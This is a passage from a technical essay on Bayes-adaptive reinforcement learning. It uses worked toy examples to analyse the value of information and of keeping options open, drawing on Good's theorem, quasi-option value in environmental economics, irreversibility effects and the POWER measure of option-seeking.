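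Because the robot doesn't know which door leads where, having both rooms within reach is worth half as much to it. But it can also learn from the noise, which would be useless to a robot that already knew the layout. After the discount for one move, the opportunity to reach either room is worth 0.45 and the information from the noise is worth 0.27. The ramp is worth 0.5, so the unsure robot would not enter the hall for the opportunity alone.

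Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the worth of information the agent already has, whereas the usual definition is the expected gain from an observation it has yet to make. Their value can therefore be negative if the news is bad. For example, if the new route were the only route, a failure would lower the value of the next trip from 1/2 to 1/3.

The value of opportunity also includes some of the value of learning. It is the value of a state to an agent that will act Bayes-optimally from then on, so it counts everything the agent could still learn from there. A robot beside an unread floor plan has learned nothing yet, but its position is valuable because it can read the plan. The decomposition usefully separates what an agent knows from where it is, but it does not fully separate the value of having options from the value of learning.

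Some designers reward agents directly for having influence over what happens next. One such reward, empowerment, measures how much information an agent's action carries about the next state:

I(s′;a|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s,s′).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the agent tries a variety of actions, and Lidayan and colleagues interpret it as a stand-in for the value of information. The second is small when the agent's action can be inferred from the result. Subtracting it penalises states where the agent's actions make no predictable difference, such as being caught by a predator, and so signals low opportunity.

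Empowerment can lead agents into confined spaces, although researchers usually describe it as drawing them to open places such as the middle of a room. Lidayan and colleagues point to experiments by Mohamed and Jimenez Rezende in which agents hid in a tiny corner to escape predators. Having many moves available now mattered little if the agent would soon lose them all. A Bayes-adaptive agent needs no separate empowerment reward, because it values both options and information only for the return it expects from them.

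### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The two-trip problem has so few hyperstates that we can solve it by hand. In an environment with ten states and four actions, where any action might lead to any state, each move can continue in 40 ways, so there are 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible sequences of ten moves. Storing counts merges sequences that contain the same transitions in a different order, but the agent still has 400 counts to keep and far too many hyperstates to list. Duff and Barto write that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the length of the plan, which Bellman called the "problem of the expanding grid".

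One way to plan approximately is to examine only the most promising futures. Hau and Abate extend BAMCP, the tree-search method from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. BAMCP runs many simulations from the agent's current hyperstate, using dynamics sampled from the agent's belief. In each simulation, the planner favours actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a point that no earlier one visited, the planner estimates the value of continuing from there and uses that estimate to update the values of the actions that led to it.

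A single simulation resembles Thompson sampling, because it follows one guess about the dynamics. But the planner chooses its action based on the results of many simulations, and its search tree has separate branches for different observations. It can therefore plan to listen for the lathe and then choose a door based on what it hears.

Hau and Abate's version of BAMCP handles tasks with conditions that extend over time, such as "deliver the parcel and never enter the storeroom". If a simulated robot enters the storeroom, the planner ends the simulation and gives it a value of zero, because the task can no longer succeed. In their experiments, it clearly outperformed ordinary BAMCP on such tasks.

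Large environments also make the belief hard to calculate. De Vries and colleagues train a neural network on many sample environments to turn an agent's history into an approximate belief. Their planner then simulates a set of possible futures and gives more weight to those with higher returns. They tested it on a search for the maximum of an unknown function and on a grid of squares with uncertain rewards. With a larger planning budget, the planner learned from fewer interactions and in less time.

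*EUBRL* keeps the average MDP but changes the reward, so that the agent has a reason to explore. The new reward is

(1 − u) × expected reward + u × uncertainty,

where u is between 0 and 1 and is higher for actions the agent knows less about. The agent pursues uncertainty when it knows little and reward when it knows more. The paper proves that, over a long enough period, the agent's total shortfall from the optimal policy is close to the smallest that any algorithm can guarantee. This is a strong result about learning an environment, but it doesn't make the agent Bayes-optimal. The added term rewards uncertainty even if resolving it would make no difference to any later choice.

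Other recent methods are for agents that must learn from a fixed set of past data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs were traditionally distributions over the weights of a neural network. Lin and colleagues instead use an ensemble, a collection of separately learned models, and give more weight to models that agree better with the agent's current estimates of value. They draw from the ensemble to simulate experience for training.

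Lin and colleagues acknowledge that planning with a fixed belief is a different problem from Bayes-adaptive planning, which also includes the value of learning. Their method outperforms earlier ones on standard benchmarks, so leaving out that value may not matter much when an agent has little left to learn after training. It would matter at the fork, where a robot planning with a fixed belief would take the ramp even with the lathe running.

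## When does uncertainty make open options worth more, and when less?

A robot that plans with a fixed belief takes the ramp because it assumes it will learn nothing more. Sometimes that assumption is correct, and then committing early is the right decision. Two smaller problems show when an agent with a fixed goal should commit and when it should keep its options open.

Both problems use the same two worlds, which the agent considers equally likely. Action x gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and action y gives the reverse. The agent maximizes expected reward without discounting.

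### The junction problem

The agent can take a certain reward of 0.6, which ends the problem, or move to a junction where it can choose between x and y. If it knows which world it is in, the junction is worth 1, so it goes there. If it doesn't know and will learn nothing on the way, x and y each have a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1. The junction is then worth only 0.5, so the agent takes the 0.6 and gives up both x and y.

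If a signal at the junction points to the right action with probability q, where q is at least one half, an agent that follows it earns 1 with probability q, so the junction is worth q. The agent should keep its options open only if q exceeds the sure reward of 0.6. A signal with an accuracy of 0.55 gives the agent some evidence about the world, but the agent should still take the sure reward. *Revelation Control* (2026) points out that an observation can help an agent predict the world without improving the choice it faces.

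The value of a signal also depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent gives the first world a probability of p, the junction is worth the largest of p, 1 − p and q. An agent that is 90% sure of the first world therefore gains nothing from a signal with an accuracy of 0.8. Even when the signal points to y, the first world remains more likely, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is more than 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The agent still goes to the junction, because it already knows enough to choose well there, and x alone is worth 0.9 to it.

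### The waiting problem

Here there is no guaranteed reward. The agent can take x or y now, or it can wait until it learns which world it is in and then choose, which reduces its reward by c. An agent that already knows its world gains nothing by waiting, so it acts at once and gets 1 instead of 1 − c. If it doesn't know, acting now is worth 0.5 on average and waiting is worth 1 − c, so it waits whenever c is below 0.5.

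The tiger problem, a standard test of planning with a partly observed state, has the same structure. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and opening the other door earns a reward. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) analyses a version in which the reward is 100 and listening subtracts 1 but always locates the tiger. Opening a door without listening is worth 50 on average and listening first is worth 99, but an agent that already knew where the tiger was would never listen.

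No informed agent would take the 0.6 in the junction problem either. In both problems, an unsure agent's best first move can be one that is best in neither world. Thompson sampling cannot find such moves because it only picks moves that are best in some world. It never waits, and it always goes to the junction, where it earns 0.5 if there is no signal. *Knowledge is reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) similarly argues that an agent using Thompson sampling cannot learn to ask a question or consult a map, because those actions are useless to anyone who already knows the answer.

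Another shortcut, QMDP, assumes that the agent's uncertainty will disappear after its next move, whatever that move is, so it overvalues open options. A QMDP planner values the junction at 1 and goes there even without a signal. In the waiting problem, it correctly waits if c is below 0.5, but it would also wait if waiting revealed nothing, and would keep doing so at every turn. (Arora and colleagues count QMDP among the planners that never listen for the tiger, but under the formula they give, it would listen, because listening is worth 99 and each door 50.) A planner that uses the average MDP undervalues open options because it ignores future learning. It takes the 0.6 however good the signal is, and it never waits.

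### The cost of not knowing

An unsure agent can't do better on average than an agent that knows its world. To prove this, let b(w) be the probability of world w and let V^π(w) be the expected return of plan π in that world. The plan may include learning, such as "wait, then take whichever action pays". Since no plan can beat the best plan for a world in that world,

V^π(w) ≤ max_ρ V^ρ(w),

where ρ ranges over all plans. Multiplying both sides by b(w) and adding over the worlds preserves the inequality. It holds for every plan π, so it also holds for the plan with the highest average:

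max_π Σ b(w) V^π(w) ≤ Σ b(w) max_ρ V^ρ(w).

The left side is the value of the Bayes-optimal plan, and the right side is the average of each world's best value. The average is much easier to calculate because it only requires solving each world as an ordinary MDP. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses this average as a simple upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value.

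The difference between the two sides is the value of perfect information, which is the most expected payoff the agent should give up to learn its world before it starts. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) notes that this difference is also called Bayesian regret, the agent's expected shortfall from not knowing its world. In the junction problem without a signal, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A signal with an accuracy of 0.8 raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so it provides half the value of perfect information. In the waiting problem with c at 0.1, perfect information is worth 0.1, because the agent can learn its world by waiting, which lowers its payoff by that amount.

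More uncertainty can make information less valuable. Suppose we add a third equally likely world to the junction problem, in which x and y both give a reward of 1. The agent is now less sure which world it is in, but a blind choice at the junction earns this reward two thirds of the time. The value of perfect information at the junction therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) finds the same effect for an agent whose plan has gone wrong to an unknown degree. The agent should revise its plan if the damage exceeds a threshold, so a diagnosis has value only if the agent thinks the damage could be on either side of that threshold. Greater uncertainty can spread the agent's belief over cases where it would have made the right decision without a diagnosis.

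The bound may seem to conflict with the waiting problem. On average, ignorance never makes a position more valuable, but the agent pays to keep its options open only when it is ignorant. The explanation is that a choice depends on the difference between two values, and ignorance can reduce one more than the other. Applying the bound separately to what follows each choice gives

A_unsure = A_informed − L_open + L_commit.

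A is how much better the informed agent does, averaged over the worlds, by keeping its options open than by committing. L_open is the agent's loss from ignorance if it keeps its options open, and L_commit is that loss if it commits. In the waiting problem, committing means taking x or y immediately.

| Problem | A_informed | L_open | L_commit | A_unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, no signal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
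| Junction, signal of accuracy 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Waiting, c = 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot's fork, lathe running | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Robot's fork, lathe silent | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |

Ignorance increases the average advantage of open options exactly when L_commit is larger than L_open. If committing leaves nothing more to decide, as with the sure payment or the ramp, L_commit is zero and ignorance can't increase that advantage. Ignorance can increase it in the waiting problem because the agent must choose between two commitments without knowing which is better.

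The advantage is an average, so a smaller advantage doesn't mean the agent keeps its options open less often, as the robot's fork with the lathe running showed.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses, even if the observation gives imperfect information. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Good answered that people can expect to make better decisions with more evidence. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

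For the proof, let P(e) be the probability of observing e, and let U(a|e) be the expected utility of act a after that observation. An agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever e would have been. The most it can expect is

maxₐ Σ P(e) U(a|e).

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each e, so it expects

Σ P(e) maxₐ U(a|e).

Let a\* be the best act for the agent that chooses now. After any observation, the best act is at least as good as a\*:

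maxₐ U(a|e) ≥ U(a\*|e).

Multiplying by P(e) and adding over all observations shows that looking first is at least as good as choosing now. The two are equally good only if a\* remains a best act after every observation with positive probability. The same argument gives the bound on the unsure agent if we replace acts with plans and let the observation reveal the world.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing between tax regimes. If it can give each state the regime that maximises income there, national income will be at least as high as under any single regime. The states correspond to possible observations and the regimes to acts.

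Tarsney relates the theorem to the agent's options. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It can also make new lotteries available, giving the agent more options even when its possible actions stay the same. Without a signal at the junction, every way of choosing between x and y gives a 50% chance of payment. With a signal that is 80% accurate, the agent can raise that chance to 80% by following the signal, lower it to 20% by doing the opposite, or get anything in between by randomising.

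The theorem concerns what the agent expects, which can differ from what happens. A signal with an accuracy of 0.8 still misleads the agent one time in five. The agent may also be wrong about the signal's accuracy. If it believes the accuracy is 0.8 when it is 0.55, it will turn down the sure payoff of 0.6 and earn 0.55 on average.

### The theorem's conditions

The observation must be free, counting the time it takes and any opportunities the agent loses. If c is 0.7 in the waiting problem, waiting leaves the agent with 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 it can expect now. The option to wait still does no harm, because the agent can decline it. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) makes this distinction for laboratory tests, which can cost more than they are worth even though a free option to run one cannot have negative value.

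Looking must also leave the available acts and their consequences unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check that it is dry, so it is already spent when it is needed.

This condition matters for Bayes-adaptive agents because they often learn by acting. Listening to the lathe from the hall changes only the robot's belief, so Good's theorem applies. Trying the new route in the two-trip problem uses one of the trips, so the theorem does not imply that the robot should try it. The Bellman equation for hyperstates covers both cases because it includes the reward and change of state that come with each observation.

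The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who revises his beliefs correctly and then chooses the worst act. If he knew this about himself, he could have good reason to avoid new information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) observes that an assistant gains nothing by asking a question if it will do the same thing whatever the user replies. A Bayes-optimal agent expects to use information well because it plans to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.

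Ahmed and Salow question another assumption, that the possible observations are mutually exclusive. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. An observer can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those numbers are even. Looking therefore always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem more likely.

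Suppose a bookmaker sells bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Someone who looks before betting will buy the losing bet, and so will do worse than someone who doesn't look and rightly buys neither. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence from perception works like this. The problem doesn't arise in Bayes-adaptive planning, because the agent sees exactly which state comes next and knows how likely that state was under each candidate model of the dynamics.

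Other failures involve people who respond to the agent or predict its choices. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites Hirshleifer's 1971 demonstration that information can reduce welfare because of how others react to it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a predictor who fills two boxes according to whether she expects the agent to look out of the window. The weather outside is irrelevant to what the boxes contain, but the agent's decision to look is evidence about what they contain. An agent acting alone in an MDP with fixed dynamics does not face these problems.

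### Information that arrives in time

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to accept free information, but not necessarily a reason to keep its options open. The value of keeping them open depends on whether the agent will receive information that could change its choice while the relevant options are still available. If the agent could learn which world it is in before choosing between the junction and the sure payment, it would not need to go to the junction to find out. If it could learn this only after choosing between x and y, the information would come too late.

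*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) studies MDPs in which information improves over time while some actions expire. It compares the gain from adapting with the loss from delay. The gain from adapting is the value of waiting and then choosing, minus the value of waiting and then taking an action fixed in advance. The loss from delay is the value of taking that fixed action now, minus the value of taking it later. In the waiting problem, the gain is (1 − c) − (0.5 − c) = 0.5 and the loss is c, so waiting is better when c < 0.5, as before.

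If y disappears while the agent waits, the agent still learns which world it is in, but it can no longer take y if it is in the second. Waiting is then worth 0.5 − c, so it is never better than taking x immediately. If y disappears only with probability r, waiting is worth 1 − r/2 − c. With c at 0.1, the agent should wait as long as r is below 0.8. It can accept a large risk of losing y because it will need y only half the time.

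Keeping an option available may take resources even if the agent never uses it. Economists have studied this problem since Arrow and Fisher (1974), and *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies their idea to AI agents that condense their records. Such an agent can spend resources to keep access to an original source, then decide whether to consult it once it knows what a user wants.

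Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later request will make the source useful. Its information would then add 0.5 to the agent's reward, but consulting it would subtract 0.1. Access is worth 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12 in advance, so the agent should keep it only if doing so reduces its reward by less than that. If there is also a 25% chance that the source will have failed by then, and the agent can find out only by consulting it, access is worth 0.3 × (0.75 × 0.5 − 0.1), or about 0.08. The agent should then no longer give up 0.1 to keep access, as it would have for a reliable source.

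## Does the prospect of learning always favour reversible choices?

Since the 1970s, environmental economists have asked how people should treat a choice they can't undo when they expect to learn more later. They usually compare two agents that have the same beliefs today but will learn different amounts before their next choice. The two unsure robots at the fork differ in this way because only one can hear a lathe from the hall.

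### Information that arrives on its own

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between preserving and developing wild land. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose developing a valley earns 1 more in the first period than preserving it. In the second period, developed land earns 10, while preserved land earns 18 if a local plant has medical uses and 0 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely. Development is permanent, but planners who preserve the valley in the first period can still develop it in the second.

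Planners who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages expect preserved land to earn 9 in the second period, less than the 10 they would get by developing it then. Developing now is worth 11, so they develop now. But if researchers will have learned by the second period whether the plant is useful, planners who wait can keep the valley if it is and develop it if it isn't. Waiting is then worth (18 + 10)/2 = 14. The planners who used averages made the same mistake as the average-MDP robot that took the ramp.

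Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the extra worth of a reversible choice that comes from being able to use later information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it as the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the averages. If P and D are the second-period payoffs of preserved and developed land, it is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) = 14 − 10 = 4.

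It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't be harmful in Good's theorem.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this value as a tax that would correct the planners' mistake. If planners had to pay 4 to develop now, they would compare 11 − 4 = 7 with 10 and preserve the valley. They should still develop now if doing so earned 5 more in the first period, instead of 1 more, because development would then be worth 15 in total and waiting is worth 14.

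Hanemann, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He interpreted quasi-option value as the value of information if the planners don't develop first. In the valley, planners who will learn nothing more can get 11 by developing now, and planners who will learn about the plant can get 14 by waiting. The information is worth 3 overall, but 4 to planners who have already decided to wait. If developing now earned 5 more, the information would be worth nothing overall, because planners would develop with or without it, but the quasi-option value would still be 4.

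Investment theorists use "option value" for a different quantity. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, identifies it as the net value of preservation when the planner will learn. In the original example, this value is 14 − 11 = 3.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might be used to breed corn that regrows every year. They gave preservation a 25% chance of any benefit from this and development a 90% chance of any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

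Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general proof that, for yes-or-no choices like these, an agent that would keep its options open with poor information would also do so with better information. A fully irreversible choice leaves the agent nothing more to decide, so better information adds nothing to that choice's value, whereas it can raise but never lower the value of the reversible choice.

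### Choices of degree

Most decisions allow partial commitment. A planner can pave part of a field, and a firm can order some of its machines now and the rest later. Economists say that the irreversibility effect holds when the prospect of better information leads an agent to make a more flexible first choice. In Epstein's sense, one signal is better than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it as with the other.

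Suppose an agent chooses an amount x₁, receives a signal and then makes a second choice. Let J(x₁, b) be its highest expected payoff after choosing x₁ and arriving at belief b. The marginal value of x₁ is what a little more of it would add to J. Epstein proves that better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged if this marginal value is convex in b, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged if the marginal value is concave in b. If the marginal value is neither convex nor concave, some improvements in information will raise the best x₁ and others will lower it.

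An agent's possible later beliefs must average out to its present one. A better signal spreads them further apart without changing that average. This raises the average value of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers that of a concave function.

In Epstein's convex case, a planner can turn farmland into roads but not roads into farmland. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. An extra acre will be worth 4 more as farmland than as road in the first, and 4 less in the second. If the planner comes to believe the second world is more likely, they will pave the acre later, so having kept it adds nothing. The marginal value of keeping the acre is therefore the larger of zero and its expected advantage as farmland.

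In the concave case, a firm can order a machine now for 5 or later for 6. The machine will be worth 10 in the first world and 2 in the second. Ordering now saves the firm 6 if it would otherwise have bought the machine later, and gives it a machine worth less than 6 if it would not. The marginal value of ordering now is therefore the smaller of 6 and the machine's expected worth.

| Probability of first world | Value of keeping an extra acre | Value of ordering an extra machine now |
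|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

An agent that will learn nothing stays in the middle row. An agent that will learn which world it is in ends up in the top or bottom row with equal probability, so on average the acre is worth 2 and the machine is worth 4. The planner therefore keeps more farmland, and the firm, which would have paid 5 for a machine worth 6, now waits. Better information raises the first choice in one case and lowers it in the other, but both agents become more flexible.

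As at the junction, a better signal has no effect if it could not change a later choice, for example if the planner would pave the extra acre whatever the signal was.

### When learning weakens the case for caution

When a choice is a matter of degree, we need a definition of flexibility to say whether it is cautious. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, formalised flexibility for sequences of decisions and related its value to how much information an agent expects to receive. As Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, they define one position as more flexible than another if, at any given cost, an agent can reach everything from the first that it could reach from the second, and possibly more.

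This is stricter than the comparison in Turner and colleagues' theorems, which require only that one set of futures contain a relabelled copy of another. Before the robot moves from its fork, it can reach everything in the building. In the junction problem, going to the junction leaves two actions available and taking the sure payment leaves none. But the agent can no longer get the sure payment from the junction, so neither position is more flexible by Jones and Ostroy's definition.

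Jones and Ostroy also prefer to speak of the variability of beliefs rather than the quality of information. A person's beliefs can change a lot because the evidence is good or because the person was very unsure to begin with, and flexibility may be useful in either case.

But even with a clear definition of flexibility, the irreversibility effect can fail. Let N be the value of a first choice if the agent will learn nothing more, and let I be the value of the information that will arrive after that choice. An agent that will learn should maximise N + I. Learning therefore favours flexible choices if I increases with flexibility, a condition that *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005) also identifies. In the all-or-nothing choice, I is zero for the irreversible option, so the condition always holds.

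The prospect of learning may not favour the more reversible choice when someone is deciding how much to save. Spending less now leaves more choices later. In Epstein's model, a person divides their wealth between three periods. Money kept for the last period earns an uncertain return, which the person may learn about before deciding how much to spend in the second. How this information affects saving depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. Suppose that money kept for the last period is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter, and that there is no other interest or discounting. These are the shares of wealth the person should save in the first period.

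| Relative risk aversion | Will learn nothing | Will learn the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Information has two opposing effects on saving. It lets the person make better use of each unit saved, which is a reason to save more. It also lets them expect a better future from the same savings, which is a reason to spend more now. With a risk aversion of 2, the second effect is stronger. The information is worth twice as much to someone who has saved half as much, so I falls as savings rise.

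A Bayes-adaptive agent maximises expected return, but it can face the same trade-off. If its reward grows less than proportionally with the resources it uses, the prospect of learning can lead it to use more of them now.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar result when they examined the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption. Scientists will learn more about how severe the damage is before the second period. The question is whether people should consume less now because scientists will know more later.

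For many common utility functions, the prospect of learning favours reversible choices only if relative risk aversion is below 1. More generally, the effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, where v is utility. Prudence measures how strongly a person saves against future risks. The prospect of learning reduces present consumption only if P is greater than 2A. Better information improves later decisions, which makes people less worried about the future, but it also makes their later exposure to the risk more variable. The second effect outweighs the first only for sufficiently prudent people.

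In one simulation, a future signal would move the probability of the higher damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of this signal cut present consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if people could not actively remove the accumulated toxin. With a risk aversion of 2, better information increased consumption if people could remove the toxin. If they could not, a small improvement in information could raise or lower consumption, depending on how good the information already was. Since published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, the model does not settle what people should do.

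Climate policy has the same difficulty. Ulph and Ulph (1997) show in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about the damage.

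Irreversible damage still matters. In the farmland and road examples, today's choice affects the later period only by limiting what the planner can do. In the climate and toxin models, it also directly affects how well off people will be, and this can outweigh the value of flexibility. Caution may also have irreversible costs. Gollier and colleagues mention Kolstad's point that a country that builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is low can't immediately recover its investment.

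### Learning by acting

In the cases so far, the information arrives whatever the agent does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as distinct from dependent learning, where the irreversible act itself produces the information. Bayes-adaptive agents often learn in the second way, as the robot did when it tried the new route.

*Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad, 1984) and *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman, 1984) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion changes when what can be learned depends on the action taken. Fisher and Hanemann agree. For example, if drilling is the only way to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea, developers' uncertainty is a reason to drill.

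However, it may be a reason to drill only a little. Suppose the planners in the valley can learn about the plant only by clearing a tenth of the land for a trial, which earns an extra 0.1 now. If the plant is useful, the valley yields 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2 in the second period. If not, the planners develop the rest and earn 10. The trial is worth 0.1 + 13.6 = 13.7, compared with 11 for developing everything now and 10 for developing nothing until the second period. The planners should therefore clear a tenth of the valley to learn what to do with the rest.

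Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in conservation decisions, because biologists can usually study a plant without anyone developing its habitat. That is reasonable for conservation, but an agent alone in an unfamiliar environment has no one else to gather information for it.

Learning by acting can also favour caution. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) consider people who doubt that emissions cause global warming. Either a large cut or a large increase in emissions would help test whether emissions cause warming, but the increase would be irreversible. The doubters therefore have a reason to cut emissions, and in some cases they should cut more than people who are already convinced.

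Learning can favour destroying an option, as adding a third action to the two worlds of the junction problem shows. As before, x gives a reward of 1 only in the first world and y only in the second. The new action, z, gives 0.6 in both. The agent can take only one of the three actions. Before it does, it can run a test that reveals which world it is in but destroys z.

If the agent doesn't test, its best choice is z, so keeping all three actions is worth 0.6. If it tests, it loses z but can then take whichever of x and y gives the reward, so testing is worth 1. An agent that knows the dynamics gets 1 either way, so it gains nothing by testing and would refuse a test that reduced its reward at all. Ignorance therefore gives the agent a reason to make an irreversible choice here, whereas in the waiting problem it was a reason to delay one.

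The agent would have no reason to test if it were about to learn which world it is in anyway, because keeping all three actions would then also be worth 1. Like the signal at the junction, the test must also be more than 60% accurate to be worthwhile.

Whether testing leaves the agent with more options depends on whether we count actions or plans. Testing reduces the number of actions from three to two, but the agent can then choose its action based on the result, which gives it four contingent plans instead of three.

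| Plan | Reward in first world | Reward in second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, take x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No test, take y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No test, take z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test, take x whatever the result | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Test, take y whatever the result | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test, take the action that pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test, take the action that doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting plans gives the right answer here, but it would also favour testing if z paid 1.2, when the agent should simply take z. Nor does it matter to the count which action the test destroys. Suppose the test destroyed x instead of z. The agent would still have two actions and four contingent plans, but it would earn only 0.6 in the first world and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.8. Losing x would therefore reduce the value of testing by 0.2, while losing z doesn't reduce it at all, even though z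 has the higher average reward before the test. (A test that destroyed all three, as a fatal experiment would, would be worth nothing however much it revealed.)

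## Is it the same to be unsure of the environment and to be unsure of the goal?

The agents at the junction and in the waiting problem had fixed goals and were unsure of their environment. The option-counting theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Both kinds of calculation average over possibilities, but whether a conclusion from one applies to the other depends on who is unsure and on whether the agent learns the truth before it has to choose.

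### Who is unsure

In the junction problem without a signal, the agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or go to a junction and choose between x and y. Suppose the agent and an observer both know that x leads to the workshop and y to the storeroom. The agent gets 1 for reaching the room it wants and 0 for reaching the other. The observer doesn't know which room the agent wants and thinks each is equally likely. The agent does know, so it goes to the junction and earns 1.

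Now suppose the observer knows the agent's goal but not which of the two worlds it is in, while the agent knows both. It again goes to the junction and earns 1 in either world.

If the agent itself doesn't know its world, it must use one plan for both, and as before it takes the 0.6.

| Who is unsure | Of what | Expected reward | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer | The agent's goal R | Σ p(R) max_π V^π(R) = 1 | Junction |
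| The observer | The agent's world w | Σ b(w) max_π V^π(w) = 1 | Junction |
| The agent | Its own world w | max_π Σ b(w) V^π(w) = 0.6 | Sure reward |

An unsure observer takes the highest value that a fully informed agent can achieve in each world and averages those values. An unsure agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it has to choose the plan with the highest average value across them. By the bound on the value of an unsure agent's plans, that plan's average value can't exceed the observer's average over the same worlds.

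The two can also lead to different predictions even when the same tendency holds in every possible world, as the junction and waiting problems showed. So even if Turner is right that every reasonable model of a task would show the same tendencies, this applies only to agents that know which model is correct.

Turner and colleagues average over goals from the point of view of an observer who expects to deploy a system in a known environment but doesn't know exactly what reward it will have. Its designers may, for example, add bonuses for curiosity. The system itself knows its reward.

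### An agent that doesn't know its own goal

POWER has another interpretation, however. Suppose an agent's own reward function is a random draw from some distribution, and the agent will find out which one it has before it makes its next choice. Its expected return is then the average, over reward functions, of the best it could do with each. This is the average optimal value from which Turner and colleagues construct POWER. Apart from the normalisation, POWER is therefore the value of a state to an agent that is about to learn its own goal. Rearranging the definition gives

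E[V\*(s)] = E[R(s)] + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s).

If every state has the same average reward, an agent that will learn its rewards just after its next move should choose the action that leads to the highest expected POWER.

In the row of three rooms, an agent that already knows its rewards should enter the middle room first under most reward functions, even though the near room has more POWER. But an agent that will learn its rewards on arrival should always enter the near room, because it can still reach all three rooms from there. Here, not knowing its goal gives the agent a stronger reason to keep its options open, just as not knowing its environment did in the waiting problem.

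The reason disappears if the agent will never learn its rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that watches an expert and works out how probable it is that the expert is pursuing each possible reward function. They prove that the best single policy for the learner is the one that would be optimal for the average reward function. If a policy's discounted visits to state s are f(s), its average value over reward functions is

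E[Σ f(s) R(s)] = Σ f(s) E[R(s)],

so only the average rewards matter.

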